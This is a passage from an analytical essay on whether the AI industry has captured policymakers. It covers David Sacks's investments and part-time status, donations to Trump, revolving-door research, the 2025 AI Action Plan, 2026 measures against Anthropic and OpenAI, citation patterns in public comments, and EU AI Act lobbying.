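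Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon issued in advance. Sacks replied that the Office of Government Ethics had approved them and that the job had cost him a lot of money, according to The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*. His sales removed some large conflicts, and official approval makes his remaining investments legal, but they are still relevant to his advice.

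The dispute also concerned Sacks's part-time status. A special government employee may work for the government on no more than 130 days in any 365, an average of two and a half days a week. Congress lets such employees keep outside jobs that a regular official would have to give up, and Sacks remained a partner at Craft. In September 2025, eight members of Congress asked him how many days he had worked. They calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). Craft said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay within the limit. Nobody outside the White House could check this because there was no public count of his days.

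Scott Kupor left Andreessen Horowitz to run the government's personnel office. Fortune (2025) reported that he resigned as managing partner and gave up his management role in 32 of the firm's funds, but remained a passive investor in 38 others. Michael Kratsios also left his company, Scale AI, before taking office. He disclosed $751,000 in salary and bonuses from the company, a gain of $1 million to $5 million on its shares, and vested options worth a similar amount, according to ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios*.

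Sacks's investments are good evidence of a motive, but they don't show that his advice changed because of them. Light regulation would help most of the 449 companies, and he also seems to believe in it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and one of Sacks's fiercest critics on the right, told NPR that his "bigger problem" was Sacks's judgement rather than his conflicts of interest. A decision on which Sacks's investments and beliefs favoured opposite choices would be much better evidence of whether the investments influenced him.

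Sacks's firm, Craft, also remained connected to politics after he left his job. Two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, the group that planned to score members of Congress, are senior executives at Craft, according to *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026).

### Gifts to the president's projects

AI companies and their executives gave to several causes that Trump cared about. These are some of the larger or better-known gifts:

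| Donor | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $1 million | Trump's 2025 inauguration |
| Nvidia | $1 million | Inauguration |
| Sam Altman, personally | $1 million | Inauguration |
| Nvidia | $25 million pledge, by one account | White House ballroom |
| Google's YouTube | $22 million, from the settlement of a lawsuit by Trump | White House ballroom |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC |
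| Michael and Susan Dell | $6.25 billion | Savings accounts for children, known as Trump Accounts |

The Dells' gift is by far the largest, but it puts $250 each into accounts for about 25 million children and gives nothing to Trump. It may still have earned his goodwill, since the accounts are named after him. Michael Dell sits on the science council, and his company sold $30 billion of AI servers in its 2026 financial year, according to the Revolving Door Project. Sacks also hosted a 2024 fundraiser at his San Francisco home that raised $12 million for Trump.

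The Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's early gifts to Trump brought clear "returns" in influence over policy. The timing of some decisions fits that view. For example, Coinbase co-founder Fred Ehrsam gave $1 million to the inauguration, and in February 2025 the SEC announced it was dropping its case against the company. But the SEC was then dropping its cases against much of the cryptocurrency industry, as Trump had promised during his campaign.

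Other donors got less. After Google's gift, the Justice Department kept asking a court to make the company sell its Chrome browser. Meta also gave $1 million to the inauguration, but the FTC still took it to trial in April 2025 in an attempt to break it up.

The gifts look more like insurance. A million dollars is trivial for Google, which planned to spend $185 billion on data centres and other investments in 2026. If all of a company's rivals have given, it gains no advantage over them by giving too, but it could stand out by refusing. Companies get their way by threatening politicians in Chamon and Kaplan's model, whereas here the politician could be the one threatening companies, and they might notice the threat without him saying anything.

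### How a former job, or a future one, could change policy

An official who hopes to work for a company later has a reason not to anger it. One who used to work there may take calls from old colleagues before those from strangers. Officials can also favour an industry out of conviction, because they have spent their careers among people who think its growth is good for the country. This is cultural capture if it leads to policy against the public interest. Wei and colleagues found that experts mentioned the industry's status as a channel of influence in seven of their 17 interviews.

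Or the official may simply know the subject. The White House science office had only 21 full-time employees, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025), so it could hardly write a national AI strategy without outside experts. Krishnan was part of a team that persuaded Google, Microsoft and xAI to give the government early access to their models for testing, and knowing the companies probably made that easier.

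Officials from the industry would often agree with it under any of the four explanations, so we can't tell from agreement alone which is right. Two studies in other fields isolated some of these explanations.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) used American lobbying disclosures from 1998 to 2008 to measure the value of personal ties. It followed lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. When a senator retires or loses an election, a lobbyist who used to work for that senator has the same knowledge and skill as before, but the connection loses most of its value. If the lobbyist's income then falls compared with that of other lobbyists, clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

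Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when the senator left office, or about $180,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator was more senior or sat on more powerful committees. Clients therefore paid a good deal for access to particular people, though the lobbyists kept most of their revenue. The study does not show that this access changed any law. It also covers people who moved from government to industry, whereas Krishnan and Kratsios moved from industry to government.

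In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) studied whether the hope of a future job influences American patent examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Some examiners later join the law firms that file applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared an examiner's decisions on applications from the firm that eventually hired him with his decisions on other firms' applications, and with other examiners' decisions on applications from the same firm. These comparisons make it less likely that the results are explained by some firms filing better applications or some examiners being generous to everyone.

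Patent examiners approved applications roughly 13% to 18% more often when they came from firms that later hired them. An examiner who normally approved 67 out of 100 applications would approve about 76 to 79 out of 100 from his future employer. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired him, so a preference for one familiar firm can't fully explain it. Later inventors cited the extra patents less, which suggests those patents were of lower quality.

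This study comes closer than the other to finding capture, because it identifies both a plausible motive and a measurable loss to the public. But researchers can compare the hundreds of similar decisions a patent examiner makes. That would be harder with an AI adviser, who may make only a few large decisions, each involving other officials.

Job prospects can also make officials stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) followed 336 lawyers who brought cases for the SEC. Those who later joined private law firms had on average pursued their cases more aggressively, apparently because this showed employers how good they were. Some subgroups, such as those who joined firms in Washington, looked more like the patent examiners. Whether an official benefits from being lenient therefore depends on what the next employer values, and a technology company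 seeking a friend in government may value different qualities from a law firm seeking a skilled litigator.

### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Mintz's *AI.gov Inadvertent Disclosure Reveals President’s Plan* (2025) calls Sacks its lead architect. Kratsios co-wrote the plan, and Krishnan helped shape it. Companies had sent the White House their requests that March, so we can compare those requests with the plan.

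OpenAI wanted federal relief from state AI laws for companies that voluntarily worked with the government. Google and Andreessen Horowitz also wanted national rules to override state ones. The plan recommended keeping some federal AI money from states with burdensome regulations, but added that the government should not interfere with prudent state laws. The companies got less than they asked for, probably because the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium three weeks earlier. They got more that December, when Trump signed the executive order that Sacks had helped write.

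OpenAI and Google also asked the government to protect their freedom to train models on copyrighted material. The plan did not mention copyright. Trump said at its launch that a company could not be expected to pay for every article or book its model learned from, but his remark did not change the law and left the question to the courts. Publishers, musicians and film studios had lobbied hard against the companies' request, and their well-organised opposition may have kept it out of the plan.

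The plan also contained measures that some companies disliked. One recommended exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips, which Nvidia opposed. Another required the government to buy only frontier models that reflect "objective truth" instead of what the plan called ideological bias, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). This requirement responded to a conservative complaint about AI developers.

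The industry probably influenced the plan, but its requests in March cannot be the main reason for the plan's direction. Trump had signed an order to remove barriers to AI development in his first week in office, before those requests. By then, Sacks had already been advising him and Andreessen had been a donor. If the industry shaped this policy, it did so mostly through the choice of officials, and letters sent later would show little of that influence.

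### The government against Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 the same administration took several steps that a captured government would have had little reason to take. The first was against Anthropic. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that might let a foreign enemy sabotage American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

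Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government was probably punishing the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

On 2 June Trump signed an order for a voluntary system in which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Sacks said the order was not the start of an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. He said it "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

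Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and concludes that the United States now has AI model licensing in practice.

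In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

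### Regulation, favouritism or punishment

Some of this looks like ordinary regulation. Only two months before the export controls, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to carry out cyberattacks, which might have alarmed even a government with no view on the company. OpenAI also faced the restrictions and subpoenas, even though its president and his wife had given $25 million to Trump's super PAC.

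Anthropic still received the harsher treatment. The government forced it to withdraw models that were already on sale, but only asked OpenAI to limit a release. This difference would suggest favouritism only if Anthropic had no chance to comply voluntarily, because a fair regulator might also ask first and use force only when a company refused. The Pentagon dispute is harder to explain this way. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out the same two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow, although OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes". If the Pentagon accepted those limits from OpenAI, the limits alone don't explain why it tried to drive Anthropic out of government work.

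Political punishment explains that dispute better. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium, and Sacks had accused it of trying to capture its regulators. In a memo to staff that leaked in March, Dario Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump, while people at OpenAI had. He later apologised for the memo's tone. Amodei had a stake in the dispute, but the judge in California also thought retaliation was likely. Her preliminary finding did not cover the June export controls, which had a more plausible security reason.

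The subpoenas are the hardest to interpret. An agency that wanted only to hurt Anthropic would not have needed to include OpenAI, but an agency investigating several companies can still treat one of them more harshly. The investigation's conclusions and any penalties will be better evidence of whether the agency is targeting Anthropic than its decision to investigate.

None of this fits the idea that the AI industry as a whole controls the executive branch. Some companies may still be using the government against a competitor, a narrower kind of capture that Stigler's theory would predict. Proving this would require evidence that a rival asked for the measures against Anthropic or helped design them. OpenAI gained business from the Pentagon's decision, but that doesn't prove it caused Anthropic's dispute with the government.

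Outsiders could learn more by comparing how the government treated models of similar ability. If the government restricted every model above a published threshold, regardless of who made it, that would look like regulation. Outsiders cannot make this comparison yet. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that the administration would not explain how the voluntary system worked.

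The secrecy also makes gifts and connections more valuable. A company can hire a lawyer to help it follow published rules, but if its product depends on an official's unexplained judgement, it needs to be on good terms with that official. In June 2026, Trump was also considering government stakes in AI companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). With such stakes, the government could lose money because of its own rules, and it would have a reason to favour the companies it had invested in.

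### Waiting periods and public hiring

Many proposals to limit the revolving door between government and industry call for longer cooling-off periods, during which former officials may not lobby the government or take certain jobs. A short ban only slightly weakens the incentive created by a possible company job. Suppose an official thinks she has a 20% chance of getting a company job that would pay an extra $500,000 a year for five years. That prospect is worth 0.2 × $2.5 million = $500,000. If she has to wait a year and loses only the first year's pay, it is still worth $400,000.

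A ban on contacting former colleagues is better aimed at the problem that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found, because it stops lobbyists from selling their connections when those are freshest. It would have done little about Sacks, though, because he can officially advise the president as co-chair of the science council.

Waiting periods can also apply to people entering government. President Biden's appointees had to pledge that for two years they would stay out of matters closely related to their former employers, but Trump revoked the order requiring this pledge on his first day back in office. The pledge would have barred Kratsios from handling a contract with Scale AI but not from writing the Action Plan, because a national strategy affects the whole industry rather than one employer. Requiring officials to sell their investments, or at least disclose their value, would have addressed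 the complaints about Sacks more directly.

If strict rules require a researcher to give up her investments and wait years before returning to her profession, she may refuse a government job, and the officials who remain will depend more on what companies tell them.

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise within government so that officials need less help from the industry. The administration's Tech Force is a partial attempt to do this. The administration plans to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for two years, some of them from Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). They will bring skills the government lacks, but those who expect to return to their former employers will have a reason to please them, much as the patent examiners did. Agencies could reduce this risk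 by assigning the technologists to jobs such as improving government software and leaving decisions about their former employers to others.

Permanent experts would have less reason to please a future employer, but they are expensive. Most federal specialists earn less than $200,000 a year, about a quarter of what Kratsios reported from Scale AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has attracted researchers from leading companies partly by paying well above normal civil service rates. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has struggled to keep even its director. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job and gave no reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026).

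## What companies tell regulators

Agencies without enough AI experts get much of their information from the companies they oversee. Companies provide some of it privately and some through a public procedure called notice-and-comment. Congress often passes a broad law and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules. The agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may send written comments, and the agency must consider them before issuing the final rule. Agencies also invite comments through requests for information, sometimes before they have decided whether to propose a rule.

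About a decade ago, the Supreme Court said that agencies have a procedural duty to consider and respond to comments under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking (Levin 2025). A court may therefore overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important comment.

A company knows how it trained a model, what its tests found and how customers use the model, but officials usually don't. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that debating AI companies on technical details was like arguing with the military about its own statistics. Officials who avoid such debates may write rules that nobody can follow, or that miss the real danger. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations,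 which favours whoever has the data.

### Too much information

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) defines information capture as the "excessive use of information and related information costs" to gain control over an agency's rules. A company can wear down officials and rival groups with letters, calls, reports and legal arguments without persuading anyone that it is right. Wei and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include framing an issue or withholding facts.

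Wagner blames what she calls filter failure. People usually keep a message short because the reader may stop reading, but the law requires officials to consider everything they receive. Companies that may later sue also have a reason to submit as much as possible. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin 2025) describes research in which organised interests filed huge comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for litigation, while individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information.

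If the comments on a rule run to 5,000 technical pages and a specialist needs six minutes per page, checking them all takes 500 hours, or about three months for one person. An agency with six specialists could finish in two weeks, and a large company could hire consultants, but a consumer group with one analyst would probably give up. The agency would then hear detailed criticism only from the industry.

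Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist pressure and companies are not trying to manipulate them. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, because their definition requires intent. Wagner's main examples are EPA rules on pollution and toxic substances, so we need separate evidence on whether AI companies flood agencies with information in the same way.

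### The evidence in 2,664 comments

Tran and colleagues looked for that evidence in federal dockets, the public files on proposed rules and requests for information. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for AI terms and got 208 results. From these they chose 40 dockets that were closely related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The 40 dockets came from ten agencies and held 13,698 comments.

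They then excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of them from individuals. They also removed duplicates from letter-writing campaigns, including near-identical letters from people in the entertainment industry who opposed copyright exceptions for AI companies. That left 2,664 substantive comments.

The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find citations in the comments, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. On 101 comments they had marked up by hand, it found about 90% of the sentences that contained citations, and about 82% of its selections were correct. Simple rules, such as looking for web addresses ending in .gov, sorted most of the 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Claude Opus 5 looked up the rest. The researchers checked 623 of its most confident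 answers, and 620 were right.

Long comments usually cite more sources, so Tran and colleagues used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length. The model also allowed for differences between dockets and between organisations. A typical business comment cited about four sources, and the ratios imply these figures for the others:

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business, at equal length | Approximate citations in a comment of typical length |
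|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The gap was widest for research articles: universities cited about eight times as many as businesses did, and civil society organisations more than three times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues conclude there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

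The result is weaker evidence against Wagner's theory than it looks, because she is concerned with volume and the comparison holds comment length constant. In the same model, doubling a comment's length is associated with about 2.4 times as many citations, so a business comment would cite about as many sources as a university comment half as long. Tran and colleagues also left out supplementary attachments, which are an obvious way to overload a record, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment.

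Citations also show only part of what an agency learns. A company may cite nothing but describe unpublished tests of its own model, giving officials information that nobody else could provide.

Trade associations also complicate the comparison. They cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses, so counting the two together would narrow the gap between industry and everyone else. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally while their associations make the legal case. Associations can also give officials the impression that an industry agrees, which one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees called "by far the biggest channel of influence".

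Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen the range of options officials consider, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow it. Their counts don't justify these labels, because the data don't record which policies a comment favoured, and a group can cite twenty sources that all support the same law.

### Citing one's own work

Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how often they cited their own evidence. They had expected AI businesses to do this more than others, as an earlier study of public health consultations had found the food industry did. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 55.8% cited their own organisation at least once, and 38 commenters made 54.8% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions.

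For research articles alone, 15.6% of the works that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40.3% for universities. These figures contradict the discussion section by Tran and colleagues, which says that businesses refer to their own research most often. Preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, made up 64.1% of businesses' self-cited research, against 38.5% for universities. Officials should be more careful with an unreviewed paper by a company that has a stake in the rule. But preprints are normal in AI research, and they made up 41.9% of all the research citations in the comments.

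Tran and colleagues excluded short comments, which removed 8,327 submissions by individuals, so their study mostly covers organisations and people with the time to write at length. They also cannot say how the citations affected officials, since many of the dockets have not led to a rule.

Public comments don't include what companies say in private meetings. Jensen Huang met with Trump in person to argue for chip sales, and a company with such access has little reason to put its best arguments in a document its rivals can read. If the companies with the most influence write the least, their comments will understate their influence.

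### Do comments change rules?

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 to test whether federal agencies favour business when they revise their rules. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments. This may show bias, but businesses may also have pointed out more practical problems or asked for changes that were easier to make.

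A newer study by Alexander Love, *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), covers 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023. According to Tran and colleagues, Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while deciding policy for themselves. An agency may therefore cite a company's comment many times in a final rule and reject it each time.

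The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found a similar pattern in rules with large economic effects, where agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, and less often when it asked for a substantive change. They answered objections to a rule's legal basis in detail but rarely changed the policy because of them.

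These findings are compatible with the Yackees' result. Suppose an agency responds to 90 comments from businesses and 90 from other groups, and changes its rule for 40 of the business comments and 20 of the others. The agency makes no change for two-thirds of the comments, but businesses still succeed twice as often as the other groups.

Comparing the proposed and final versions of a rule does not show how much comments matter. Agencies drop two-thirds of the obligations they propose for companies, according to Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. Commenters may have persuaded them to do so, but officials may also have found their own mistakes or received new instructions from the White House.

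Influence before the agency publishes a proposal would not show up in this comparison, because a company that persuades officials to leave an obligation out of the first draft doesn't need to comment on it later. Holm and Goodwin cite research that documents extensive influence by organised commenters both before and during the formal comment period.

### What experts see and what journalists report

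Wei and colleagues asked people who had watched this process. In January and February 2024 they conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These were the most common answers:

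| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Officials' regard for the industry | 7 |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Interviewees said companies warned of an AI race with China, offered their own voluntary safety policies as a model for regulation, and steered discussion towards engineering details. Advocacy included private meetings, dinners and briefings. One expert said elected officials felt they had to meet lobbyists because refusing would look like a snub.

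Information overload, the channel closest to Wagner's theory, came up in only one interview. Far more experts worried about information management, which mostly meant withholding facts. For example, OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Tran and colleagues' method cannot detect this, because a docket does not list what a company withheld. In AI policy, missing information may be a bigger problem for officials than too much information.

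The numbers count the experts who mentioned a channel and don't measure how much it changed policy. Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured US AI policy. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and interviewed them before AI companies and investors began spending heavily on elections. Only four named donations and gifts as an important channel.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, hype and bribery, and then looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection researchers had shared with each other, and 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025.

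Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none in common for 35. After discussing their differences, they settled on 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and to get around the law. The most frequent justification, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

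Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure the extent of capture or show what causes it, but they still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their count can't support that conclusion because it depends too heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the shared articles but only 3% of the Reuters reports. The count could also include the same dinner ten times if ten articles reported it, and it would miss any dinner that no journalist heard about.

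The count also doesn't measure whether a company succeeded or whether the public was worse off. Letters from Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz about California's SB 1047 would both count as lobbying, even though the companies wanted different things and got different results. The list is more useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for.

### Safety research as a reason to wait

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use technical safety work to replace binding oversight with standards that the industry controls. This form of agenda-setting is harder to recognise because it uses research meant to protect people. One of their examples is the evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do and what risks it poses. In 2023 OpenAI called such tests "nascent" and suggested that the government concentrate on improving them. Anthropic, in its response to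 SB 1047, gave the same immaturity as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early.

Yew and Judge say that these arguments make companies look like the technical authorities and voluntary commitments look like the responsible choice. They apply similar reasoning to privacy technology. A company that encrypts messages so that it cannot read them protects its users, but also avoids the cost of responding to government requests for those messages. Yew and Judge argue that officials who look only at the protection may miss the technology's effect on regulation, but they do not claim that the protection fails.

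California's SB 53 lets each company write its own safety framework, which partly supports concerns about regulatory capture. But the companies may have been right that the science was not advanced enough for detailed rules, and an independent scientist might have given the same advice.

When a company says the science is too young for detailed safety rules, its other positions can help show whether it is sincere. It should still support rules that would produce better evidence, such as incident reporting and outside testing, and be able to say what findings would change its mind. Anthropic's record is mixed by this standard. It endorsed SB 53, which requires incident reports, but had earlier criticised the audit rules in SB 1047.

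Some reliance on industry is unavoidable, and Wei and colleagues call industry participation an essential part of making policy. The former staffer they interviewed said that technical experts in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. Companies fund some such posts. The experts may be spreading the industry's views or stopping rules that would not work. Someone would need to examine the rules the experts opposed to tell which.

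### Who pays for the research

Officials can turn to universities for a second opinion, but many academics also depend on the industry. Large models require more computing power than most universities can afford, so researchers who want to study them often have to work with a company. Birhane and colleagues add that companies sponsor doctoral students and conferences, and employ academics who still publish under their university's name.

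A company can benefit without changing anyone's opinion. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies could support people who already agreed with them. Hall and Deardorff describe lobbying as similar support for friendly legislators, though here the company is helping a friendly professor. Even if every researcher is honest, those whose views suit the industry will have more time, students and computing power, and officials will hear from them more often.

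Journalists can have a similar effect. Birhane and colleagues cite a study that found about two-thirds of the people the New York Times quoted on AI represented technology companies, while 6% represented civil society.

These ties are easier to show than their effects on research or policy. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees once asked a group of researchers who were very critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had. Birhane and colleagues published their attack on the industry at a conference they describe as industry-sponsored. Company money clearly doesn't silence everyone, but neither example shows that it is harmless, since researchers who gave up a critical project would not appear in either.

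Charitable foundations can also choose whom to support. The lab behind the study by Birhane and colleagues receives money from several, including the MacArthur Foundation. Officials should ask who paid for a critical study as well as a favourable one. But to show that the money biased the results, they would need to compare funded and independent studies of the same question.

### Remedies for missing and excessive information

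Wagner proposes several ways to deal with excessive information. Courts could defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups has taken part in its rulemaking, which would give the agency a reason to seek out missing views. Agencies could appoint advocates for the general public, or let their staff develop their early ideas without pressure from interest groups or fear of lawsuits. These reforms may become more urgent now that anyone can produce a long comment with AI.

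Wagner also suggests making powerful interests compete, so that each exposes the weaknesses in the others' proposals. This might work for AI, because the companies often disagree. But competitors can share interests that conflict with the public's. Even Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz both objected to SB 1047's audit rules.

None of this helps when companies withhold information. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting and monitoring requirements, which would give officials facts that companies might not volunteer and let them verify what companies tell them. SB 53's incident reporting requirement is a modest example. Officials would still need enough expertise to notice when a company left something out of a report.

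Agenda-setting is harder to prevent. One expert told Wei and colleagues that disclosing meetings with lobbyists would help slightly, but most of the experts doubted that transparency would be enough. Officials would do more to prevent it by consulting other groups before writing a first draft, because a meeting log only records whom they listened to. But wider consultation takes time, and if it adds a year, the rules may apply to models that companies no longer sell.

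Wei and colleagues want researchers to have independent funding and better access to computing power and data. Birhane and colleagues want conferences to require declarations of conflicts of interest. Declarations cost little, but they do not give universities the computers they need to check companies' claims. Public computing centres could provide them, though governments would have to keep buying new equipment as the companies' models grew.

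## Lobbying over the European Union's AI Act

AI companies have also lobbied hard in Brussels, which has no equivalent of the super PAC. No donor may give a European political party more than €18,000 a year, and France bans company donations to parties. If the companies' influence depended on American campaign finance, we would expect them to have achieved much less in Europe than in the United States.

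The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, then amend the proposal and must agree on a single text. They usually do this in closed negotiations with the Commission, called trilogues. A company can therefore lobby the officials who draft a proposal, the members of Parliament who amend it, or any government with a vote. After a law passes, the Commission may still write secondary rules, and standards bodies write the technical details. Corporate Europe Observatory warned in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) that these later stages would give companies more chances to influence the AI Act.

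Lobbyists declare their spending in the EU's transparency register. According to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, the digital industry's total rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, ranks Meta first at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each. Meta's figure is less than half of what it reported spending on US federal lobbying that year.

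*Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) reports that the large technology companies held 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025, or about three every working day. AI was the most common subject, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Two groups that campaign against corporate influence, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compiled all these figures, but they took the spending figures from the industry's own declarations. Like American lobbying reports, these declarations don't show how much the industry spent on any one law.

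### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and left most others alone. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme because people can use them for almost anything. During 2022, legislators considered treating these models as high-risk by default.

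OpenAI's staff met Commission officials that June and sent them a seven-page paper in September. Perrigo obtained the paper and the Commission's record of the meeting for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). OpenAI made three requests that we can compare with later texts. It wanted legislators not to class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, to drop an amendment covering AI whose text or images people might mistake for human work, and to exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description.

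The version that Parliament adopted in June 2023 matched all three requests. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. But Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose systems, so the result can't be attributed to OpenAI alone. The exemption for minor uses was also sensible, since a badly drafted job description does far less harm than software that rejects applicants.

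OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after sending its paper, and Parliament responded by adding new duties for "foundation models", its name for powerful general-purpose models. Developers would have to assess their models' risks and disclose the use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the separate category. Its models would still be regulated, though outside the strictest category.

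### France, Germany and Mistral

Parliament still had to negotiate with the Council. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the rules for foundation models with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. Corporate Europe Observatory attributed the proposal to pressure from Big Tech and the countries' own industries.

Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that trained their own models. Mistral argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Google and Microsoft had taken a similar position because it would put most of the burden on their customers. Mistral's supporters were instead concerned that heavy duties might prevent Europe from ever producing a rival to the American companies.

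Mistral also had a well-connected adviser in Cédric O, who had been treasurer of Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign and then France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022. Macron was still president when O advised Mistral, so the connection remained useful. O also held shares in the company. Birhane and colleagues cite his later role at Mistral as an example of the revolving door.

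O had access and a financial interest in the outcome, but that doesn't prove he changed France's position. Macron already wanted a French competitor to the American developers. Days after the final deal, Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

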